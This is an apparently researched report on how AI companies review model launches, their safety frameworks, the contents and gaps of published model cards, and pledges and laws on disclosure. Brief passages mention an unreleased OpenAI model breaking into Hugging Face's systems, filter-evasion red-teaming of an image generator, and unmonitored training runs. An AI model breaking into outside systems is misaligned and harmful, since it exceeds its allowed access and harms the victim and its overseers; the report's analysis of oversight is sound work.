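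At Microsoft, a failed criterion did not automatically stop a launch. If a system missed its targets for human oversight, the team had to consult its reviewers and document a plan for managing the gap until someone could close it. For sensitive uses, the Office of Responsible AI also had to take part. If a system worked badly for some group, the team had to reconsider the design, record any factors that explained the remaining gap, and tell customers. This is a sensible way to handle small defects, but it means that a system that went through review may have failed some of its tests.

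Microsoft changed its image generator MAI-Image-1 in response to testing. Its developers first tested the model without filters and found that it produced some harmful pictures, so they added filters for prompts and images. They then tried prompts designed to get past the filters, ran an outside benchmark, and looked separately at child safety. They found that the model sometimes added children to scenes where the user had not asked for any, such as people on a trampoline. They made the filters more sensitive, accepting that this would also block some harmless pictures.

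For the next version, MAI-Image-2, the company manually reviewed more than 2,000 images and reported that "only a very small number" were potentially harmful, but gave no figure. By the rule of three, even finding none in a sample of 2,000 would be consistent with up to about 1,500 harmful images per million, assuming the sample resembled real use.

Microsoft also uses people from outside the product team. Its central AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, and ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk helped with assessments over the last year. OpenAI reported to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had worked on GPT-4o before its launch.

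Reviewers can attach conditions to a release. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through a sensitive-use review because it can act on its own. Microsoft built it to ask for the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. Microsoft also built it to refuse to evaluate individual employees. The company offered it to early users in March 2026 and to everyone in June. Microsoft reports only that tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks and other failures, and gives no rate or baseline for comparison.

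Microsoft's undated training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how the company escalates hard cases. A working group on sensitive uses can refer a case to the Aether Committee, an internal advisory body. The committee advises the senior leadership team, which decides novel, high-impact cases. A product team that disagrees with its reviewers would presumably use the same route, since the page mentions no separate appeal. The 2026 report names a Responsible AI Council, co-led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer, which holds quarterly oversight meetings.

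### Safety frameworks at Microsoft and OpenAI

For its most capable models, Microsoft adds a second procedure, described in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Staff run benchmarks on a model at several stages of training and again before deployment. These benchmarks measure general abilities, such as mathematical reasoning and software engineering, that usually appear before dangerous ones. If a model does well enough, specialists test it directly for dangerous capabilities. They try to get the model's best performance, for instance by training it further or giving it tools, because an attacker might do the same.

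The specialists then rate each capability as low, medium, high or critical. For biological weapons, a model is rated medium if it gives some help to a PhD-level expert working on a known threat, and high if it gives meaningful help to someone with only a general scientific education. Microsoft can deploy a model rated low or medium with its usual safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs further safeguards and a new assessment showing that they bring the risk down to medium or below. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't achieve that.

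Microsoft staff who recommend deploying a model must argue that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh it, and that the planned safeguards and documentation are adequate. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision, and they also judge whether the staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. As of February 2026, Microsoft had set no risk levels for two of its five tracked risks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation, so the framework did not specify how much of either would be too much. The company was still researching how to test for them.

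OpenAI more explicitly separates those who advise from those who decide. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, staff report on a model's capabilities and on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and can also decide without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

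OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each type of dangerous capability. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, objects that it is unclear how much assurance would count as enough. This is a serious gap, because the threshold only determines when OpenAI must judge whether the risks are sufficiently minimized, and that judgment depends on how its leadership interprets "sufficiently".

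OpenAI can also change its requirements in response to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that the company could release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Supporters could argue that withholding a model does little good once an equally dangerous one is available. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

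The Preparedness Framework was still in use in the autumn of 2026. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets new laws, but said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August, after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite. A few weeks later, OpenAI applied the existing thresholds to GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. The company released it with stronger protections, so a Critical rating does not in itself prevent a launch.

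### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google reviews models and applications separately. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* of February 2025 describes one set of requirements for models, such as those on training data quality, and another for the products built on them. An application that generates images or sound, for example, has to mark its output so that others can identify it as artificial. Executives with expertise in the area then examine the test results, safeguards and risks before deciding whether to launch. Two reviews make sense because the same model may go into products with very different risks.

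Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has its own Frontier Safety Framework for dangerous capabilities, which it revised in September 2025. When a model reaches a level that the laboratory considers critical, staff must write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Google can release the model widely only after an internal governance body accepts the argument. The people who want to launch therefore have the burden of proof, but the people they must convince work for the same company.

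Meta has moved toward fewer human reviews. In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond reported for NPR, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, human assessors had to approve updates to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp before release. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant AI-generated decision listing the risks and what to do about them. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements. Human review would remain available for new kinds of risk or when a team asked for it.

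Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both could be true if most decisions in those areas are minor. It then matters who classifies a decision as low-risk, and under the reported plan that would often be the team that wants to launch. Meta's most capable models have a separate procedure under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, in which a leadership team can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release.

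The clearest promise to stop was in Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pausing the development of more powerful models if it could not keep its safeguards ahead of their capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to *Time*, the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

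Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to let outside experts review it. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worried in *Time* that without a fixed threshold, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The old promise had a weakness too, since Anthropic itself judged whether its safeguards were good enough. Outsiders now get more information, but they have lost a commitment that they could have accused the company of breaking.

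The table compares who can stop a launch at each company and what triggers another review once a system is in use.

| Company | Who can stop a launch | Whom they answer to | What prompts a new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Assigned reviewers or senior leaders; for frontier models, executive officers or their delegates | The board | For products (2022 Standard), a new use, a new release stage or the passing of a year; for frontier models, six months or a material change in risk |
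| Google | Executive reviewers; for dangerous capabilities, an internal governance body | Company management | New findings from red-teaming or from research on threats |
| Meta | Product teams for much low-risk work; human reviewers for novel issues; a leadership team for frontier models | Management and, on privacy, a board committee | For privacy, any new or modified product, under a settlement with US regulators |
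| OpenAI | Company leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The board and its safety committee | A significant change in how people can use a model, or an unexpected jump in capability |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, and a trust that can appoint most of its members | The next regular risk report, or a much more capable model |

In every case, the first people who can block a launch are employees of the company that wants it. Directors can overrule them, but a board can't examine ten products a day, so in practice it depends on what managers choose to bring to it. Most triggers for a new review involve changes that the developer makes or learns about, so the travel insurer's changes to its own assistant may not prompt one.

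### A method for internal audits

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a more independent kind of review, in which a company audits an AI system before releasing it. Their colleagues included Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who had earlier helped create model cards and datasheets. The group borrowed from aviation, medical devices and finance, where companies must keep records that let an investigator reconstruct why someone approved a product.

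The audit has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors examine the intended use, compare it with the company's stated principles and consider who could suffer harm.
2. Mapping: they find out who built each part and who has a stake in it, interview staff, and begin a list of ways the system could fail.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that the developers should have produced, including model cards and datasheets, and note what is missing.
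4. Testing: they run their own tests, including attempts to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles and work with the developers on a plan to reduce the risks.

The method for listing failures comes from engineering, where it is called failure modes and effects analysis. For each part of a system, the auditors ask how it could fail, what would happen next and how serious that would be. The paper's example is an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Suppose the booth used the smile detector from the first model card, which missed a larger share of men's smiles than women's. An auditor would record that the booth might fail to photograph some men when they smile, and would rate this as fairly likely but not very harmful. The same error in a system for detecting distress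 in hospital patients would be far more serious.

In this method, the auditors treat the model card as one piece of evidence, alongside interviews and their own tests. They are separate from the people who built the system, unlike a product team that answers its own questionnaire. Because they work inside the company, they can see code, training data and internal messages that it would never show outsiders. But they depend on the company for their jobs, and Raji and colleagues accepted that internal audits can't replace external ones. Their paper illustrates the method with a hypothetical case, so it doesn't show whether the method would catch more problems than an ordinary launch review, or whether managers would act on the findings.

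### How researchers rated the safety frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, rated what twelve companies promise in their safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quoted the relevant passage and explained their reasoning.

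Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest for governance, where the median was 20% and the best practices together would have earned 75%. Governance can improve without a scientific breakthrough, because a company can appoint a risk officer or commission an audit even if no one knows how to measure a model's ability to deceive.

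Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a senior executive in charge of risk in any detail. It was often unclear on paper who made the final decision or could veto a launch. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because they relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Many also qualified their commitments with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", including in passages about pausing development.

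The scores are harder to interpret than the individual findings. Siméon Campos, a co-author, also led the work on the risk management framework behind the criteria, and a different group might have chosen or weighted the criteria differently. AI developers have not had the decades that nuclear engineers have had to learn how their systems fail, so a low score partly reflects how new the field is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that companies may be using the frameworks mainly to develop their own practice. Flexible wording helps with that, because a company that promised a specific test in advance might have to keep running it after a better one became available. But flexible wording is a poor basis for holding companies to account, and new laws in Europe and California use the frameworks for that purpose.

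The ratings also cover documents that have since changed. In February 2026, Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its framework's list of risks. Anthropic earned its top score before it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

### Policy and practice

All of this describes what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for a commitment if it appeared in the framework, and they caution that companies may do less or more than they have written. A company with a vague policy and careful reviewers could make better decisions than one with a detailed policy that its staff don't read.

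Outsiders can tell little about how a company assesses risk. Readers of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, would not have known that responsibility for this work changed in the summer of 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web, noted that both sides agreed that senior staff within existing teams now had responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The new arrangement might work as well as the old one, or it might leave important risks that no team covers.

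The same month, OpenAI disclosed a gap in its monitoring, which it had long described as an important part of how it develops models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on what it considered the riskiest work and had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. OpenAI then extended the monitoring, paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The pause is good evidence that safety concerns can slow the company down even when that sets back its work. But the company learned from a break-in that its safeguards were too weak, and its earlier general statements about monitoring were true even while some runs went unmonitored.

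When a policy leaves decisions to executives' discretion, compliance is hard to judge even for someone with full access. If the policy requires executives to decide whether a risk is acceptable, they comply by deciding, whether they spend ten minutes or a month on the evidence. An auditor could easily end up checking only the paperwork, as Power warned. To judge whether the review affected anything, the auditor would need records of which launches the reviewers delayed or refused, and how often executives overruled them. Microsoft presumably has such records for the more than 1,900 sensitive uses that employees have submitted since 2019. Outsiders would learn more about the review from even a yearly count of how many uses Microsoft refused or sent back for changes than from another description of the review's stages.

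## What published model and system cards contain and leave out

People outside a company rarely see its launch review records, so the published card is often their best evidence of what the company tested. Several groups of researchers have read cards in bulk or scored companies on everything they make public, and the gaps they found depend on who wrote the card. Developers who share open models usually describe the training but not the tests, while large companies publish many test results but little about their training data. Neither publishes much about what happens after release.

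### 32,111 cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the model cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 74,970 models on the platform, 32,111 (42.8%) had a card, and these accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

A program searched each card for keywords that indicate a section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. The table shows how many cards had each section.

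| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Popular models had better, longer cards, averaging 521 words compared with 191 for all cards, but more than half of the top 100 still had no evaluation section. The share of cards with a training section was rising by 0.2% a week, while the shares with evaluation and limitations sections were falling.

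Many of the sections that did exist contained little. Liang and colleagues used software to group similar sentences, then labelled the groups by topic. They found test results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections. Combined with the share of cards that had an evaluation section, this means only about 4% of all cards, or some 1,300, had one with results in it. The true share of cards with results is probably higher, since developers may report them elsewhere in the card or in a linked paper. Developers who did report results tended to give one overall score, which can hide differences between groups like those in the smile detector example. Warnings about unsuitable uses appeared in only 8.1% of the sections on uses, although Mitchell and colleagues had made them a basic part of the model card.

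A keyword search can't distinguish a carefully written section from a copied one. Of the 639 cards that mentioned environmental impact, 542 had text that matched the template of an automated model-building tool. The tool measured emissions and wrote the section, so most of the developers who used it may never have thought about emissions. The section is useful to readers but reveals little about the developer's priorities.

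### Whether a better card attracts users

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards lead to more downloads. They chose 42 popular models that had no card, or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked for Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards took about 40 minutes each and averaged almost 600 words. The team uploaded 26 in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the next, and compared downloads in the three weeks before and after.

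To allow for changes that affected every model, they also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They estimated the effect by subtraction, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in downloads of models with new cards) − (change in downloads of the other models)

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the others, so the new cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), and the comparison group showed no significant change.

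American Thanksgiving does not explain why the batches differed, although the researchers suggest it may have hidden an effect in the first one. It fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after each upload. The experiment is weak evidence that cards attract users, because the batch that showed an effect had only 16 models.

Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a card is useful, because a useful card can reduce them. For example, a hospital may decide not to download a model after reading in the card that the model is unsuitable for diagnosis.

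### Cards compared with ethical guidelines

Counting sections shows whether developers follow the model card format, but the format may leave out things that readers need. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) started from 26 guidelines on AI ethics and three documentation formats, including the original model card and IBM's FactSheets. They used these and existing cards to derive 43 requirements, such as explaining how the developer protects privacy, then checked ten cards against them. Five cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five were for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

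All ten cards described the quality of the data, the training process or the results, and six included an assessment of the risks of using the model. None described how the developer would keep the model accurate over time, a requirement in ten of the guidelines. The cards rarely described measures to protect the privacy of people in the data, a requirement in 17 of the guidelines. Puhlfürß and colleagues found few descriptions of the factors that affect accuracy, such as the camera or the lighting in a photograph, even though "factors" is one of the nine sections in the original proposal. The developers wrote mainly about what their models could do and how reliably, and neglected fairness, explainability and the user's autonomy.

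Ten cards are too few to estimate how common each gap is. But half of them had already been praised and the rest belonged to popular models, so ordinary cards probably have more gaps. Developers may also be unable to supply some of the missing information. A developer who uploads a model for others to download can't monitor its accuracy in the products those people build. If the travel insurer built its assistant on such a model, only the insurer could monitor its accuracy there.

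### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Large companies publish much longer documents than most developers on Hugging Face. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these companies on everything they make public, including their system cards. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. The index has 100 questions, called indicators, and a company earns a point for each one on which it discloses enough. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model and its tests, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

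The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 and met six indicators that no other company met. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power used to train their models, how people use the models, and how the models affect the economy. Information about use might be the most valuable to the travel insurer. The index's criteria include the number of users, a breakdown of what they ask for, and reports of misuse. If the insurer knew that other businesses had tried the model for customer service, and what had gone wrong, it could design better tests of its own assistant.

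Companies did better at publishing test results, but they often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Such overlap can raise a score because the model has already seen some of the questions. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of new questions and 95% of those it has seen. If 30% of the test questions were in its training data, it will score 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 95%, or about 71%. The card would report a real test result, but one that overstates the model's accuracy on new questions by more than ten percentage points.

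Part of the fall in the average may come from changes to the index rather than from companies becoming less open. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators, asking for more specific information and adding topics such as data acquisition and monitoring, so a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. The 2025 index also included new companies, some of which scored poorly.

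The researchers also changed how they collected information. In 2024, every company in the index submitted a report about itself, and many disclosed things that had not been public before. In 2025, six companies did not submit one, so the researchers searched for the information themselves with help from AI agents and checked the results by hand. One of the six was the French company Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points. Part of that drop may reflect a decision not to take part, though declining to answer questions also makes a company less open.

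Some of the decline occurred because companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six. Of the companies that appear in all three editions of the index, Meta and OpenAI ranked highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025.

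### Safety results for Chinese models

In a more recent count, limited to safety tests, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had such a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

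A result published months after release can't help anyone decide whether to adopt the model at launch. Publishing late can also break a promise the company made to a government, though SemiAnalysis counted publications and didn't check whether companies had kept such promises.

The percentages may understate how much information users have, because companies often release one model in several sizes and versions, and a result for one may be informative about the others. The reported figures also include no comparable count for American companies. Even so, an unusually strict definition of a matching result is not enough to explain 813 releases without any safety disclosure.

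### Why two cards are hard to compare

Even if both developers have published full test results, the travel insurer may be unable to tell which of two models is better, because small decisions about how to run and score a test can change the result more than the choice of model does.

Imagine a model that has a 40% chance of working out the answer to any question on a science test, with each attempt independent of the others. The company could truthfully report any of these scores:

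| How the company runs the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Open questions, one attempt each | 40% |
| Four possible answers per question, with a random guess when the model is stuck | 55% |
| Open questions, four attempts each, counting the best | 87% |
| Open questions, one attempt each, with safeguards that refuse half of them | 20% |

The second score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25, since the model guesses correctly on a quarter of the questions it can't work out. The third is 1 − 0.6^4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. A reader who saw only "20%" in one card and "87%" in another would conclude that the models were very different.

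*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes similar choices in real reports. In its report on the model o3, OpenAI used a published test of biology protocols but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open ones. Open questions are harder and more realistic, but the change meant that the result could no longer be compared with others on the same test. Other reports describe a model as better than the average human without making clear how expert those humans were. Some give results only for a model with its safeguards switched on, so they don't show what it could do if a user got around the safeguards.

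A company has less commercial reason to look for the best prompts and tools when it tests a model for dangerous capabilities than when it runs an ordinary benchmark, where it wants a high score. If the test is whether the model can help to make a weapon, a low score makes release easier, and the company gains nothing commercially by trying harder to raise it. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't bring it out, so readers need to know what the testers tried.

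### What the STREAM standard would add

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM as a standard for reporting these tests, after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. It asks for six kinds of information:

- Threat relevance: which danger the test is about, what result would show that the model has the capability or lacks it, and an example question with an answer.
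- Construction and scoring: how many questions there are, what type they are, and how people or programs graded the answers.
- Elicitation: exactly which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they tried to get its best performance.
- Model performance: average or best scores, the uncertainty, and the number of runs.
- Baseline: how people did on the same test and who they were, or another comparison if testing people was not feasible.
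- Interpretation: what the company concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

If a model card states how many questions a test has, a reader can calculate the score's margin of error. For a score p on n questions, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that scores 62% on 100 questions has a margin of about 9.5 percentage points, so it may be no worse than one that scores 70%.

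Answers to the questions about interpretation would also help readers judge the launch review. A company that gave its experts only a day to study the results before release probably did not expect their analysis to change the decision. Readers can check whether a company kept to its own standard if it stated in advance which result would stop the launch.

Publishing every detail could help someone trying to build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving out the dangerous details but showing them to an independent body, such as a government's AI safety institute, which would add its own statement to the report. Readers would then have to trust that body, but they would no longer rely entirely on the company.

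In 2025, Staufer and colleagues made a related proposal for "Audit Cards", which would describe the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the computing power and data the evaluators had and whether anyone independent reviewed their work. These details would help a reader judge a card that mentions "external testing", since that phrase can describe either a week with a public chatbot or three months with full access to a model.

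### OpenAI's classifier for images of child abuse

A card that OpenAI (2026) published in November 2026 shows how much a developer can disclose even about a very sensitive system. It accompanies a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Platforms can already recognise known images by comparing them with digital fingerprints of material verified by investigators. A classifier is meant to find new images so that people can review them, report them and identify victims.

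The card covers most of what Mitchell and colleagues asked for in 2018, including the model's architecture, data, intended uses and known limitations. It has separate sections on offline evaluation, online evaluation and performance by demographic group, and it explains how OpenAI chose the version to launch. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit that receives reports of child sexual abuse material, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on restricted data from past cases.

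The most important result is the classifier's lower detection rate for abuse images tagged as showing Black people. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier detected 61.3% of these images, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. Out of 1,000 abuse images in each group, it would miss 387 of those tagged as showing Black people and between 97 and 155 in each of the other groups, so its miss rate was 2.5 to 4 times as high for Black people.

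A small sample is unlikely to explain the difference. If the test had included only 100 abuse images tagged as Black, the margin of error would be about 9.5 percentage points, and the upper end of the range would still be 71%. The cause is harder to establish because the tags are estimates and, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, American racial categories don't measure physical appearance. They also say the comparison with real use holds only if the test images are true to life.

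Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the original model card paper, co-wrote this article. She and her colleagues credit OpenAI with disclosing the difference and argue that it should now investigate the causes and show improvement. They say that detailed figures help other organisations decide where to set the classifier's threshold and when to have a person look at an image. A platform that knows about the lower detection rate can add other checks, which it would have no reason to do if it knew only the overall rate.

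OpenAI also evaluated the classifier on user-uploaded images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives the company's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. The images it flagged would be about twice as likely to show abuse as those the existing tool flags. These figures are consistent, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

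This is better evidence about use than the offline results, but a ratio doesn't show how often a flag is correct. Precision could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%, which would mean very different workloads for human reviewers. The comparison also doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed.

Readers can easily confuse the measures in early users' results. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts AI models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is a measure of precision. At the video company invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends partly on the company's criteria for bans. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children, which is its recall for one type of image. Because these figures measure different things, they don't contradict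 each other, and averaging them would be meaningless.

### Why developers disclose so little

Rodriguez and colleagues say that other developers of child safety classifiers do not publish model cards. An earlier Tech Policy Press article, *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, attributes this to a lack of competition. According to the article, hundreds of general-purpose models compete for developers, who prefer models with reliable performance information, but only a few suppliers sell child safety tools, so their customers have little choice.

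The Transparency Index only partly supports this explanation. Competition among the largest AI companies is intense, yet several of their scores fell in 2025, and Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the weakest topics. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A bank or an insurer can refuse to sign a contract until it sees the documentation, but someone using a free chatbot cannot. Competition may therefore encourage disclosure mainly when customers ask for it and can go elsewhere.

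Developers also have reasons to withhold information. Rodriguez and colleagues mention the fear of criticism and legal liability, a realistic concern for a company publishing a detection rate of 61.3%. Companies that train on web material may have similar worries about describing their data, since authors and publishers have sued several of them over copyright.

### Good cards for weak tests, and tests without cards

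All these counts measure what developers disclose. A company could fill in every section of a card and follow STREAM fully while describing tests that would have missed most serious failures. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests. Similarly, a company can earn a point in the Transparency Index for disclosing a test that is too easy. Better reporting still helps, because an expert who reads a full description of a weak test can recognise that it is weak, which a keyword search or a checklist can't do.

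A missing card doesn't prove that nobody tested the model. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that the Chinese companies might have run tests in private. A missing result is still some evidence of a problem, since a company that does well on a safety test usually has reason to say so, but readers can't tell whether the company ran no tests or ran them and disliked the results.

Researchers could check the cards more directly by repeating the tests in a random sample of them and comparing the results. They would need the test questions, the prompts and access to the same version of the model, which companies often do not provide. Until companies provide these, buyers may penalise the developers who disclose most. A platform that rejects OpenAI's classifier because of its 61.3% detection rate could unknowingly switch to a competitor's product that detects even fewer images of Black children, if the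 competitor has not published its rate.

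## What laws and pledges require, and whether companies comply

Governments have tried to get all the leading developers to publish their tests, so that the most open companies don't put themselves at a disadvantage. They started with voluntary pledges in 2023, and California and the European Union now have laws in force. Most of these rules concern what a company did before release, and several let the company write the standard it has to meet.

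### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models, to protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish a report on each major new model more powerful than the existing ones. According to the pledge, as quoted by Nolan and Kahn (2025) in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, the reports should include safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Nearly all of this evidence comes from before release, but the companies also promised to reward outsiders for finding flaws, and outsiders can keep looking once a system is in use.

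At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to be open about their safety evaluations, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promised to share the withheld details with their home governments and to explain what part, if any, outsiders played in assessing the risks.

The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their pledges, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the pledges with what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Their paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. Two researchers answered every question for every company, agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and settled the rest in discussion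 with their co-authors.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied for first place with 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with four. Every company reported what its model could do, which also helps to sell it. But even OpenAI earned no points for reporting limitations or appropriate uses, two of the main things Mitchell and colleagues wanted in a model card. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for all the risks named in the pledge. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on this.

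A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments promised publication of anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. Other scores were too generous. Many companies received credit for watermarking images and sound because they made no models that produce them. This credit could be worth four points, as many as Apple earned in total. The study also can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did, because those that red-teamed their models might have done so anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them.

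### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model, without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had still not published a card when Nolan and Kahn published their article a week later, and it did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model. Google published a card later in April.

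The case is evidence that Google published late, not that it skipped tests, but companies choosing a model in those weeks had Google's benchmark claims and no account of the risks. OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's system card, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail. The pledges carried no penalty for late or incomplete reports.

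### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which have over $500 million in annual revenue.

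The law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and its review of the evidence before release. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which tests to run.

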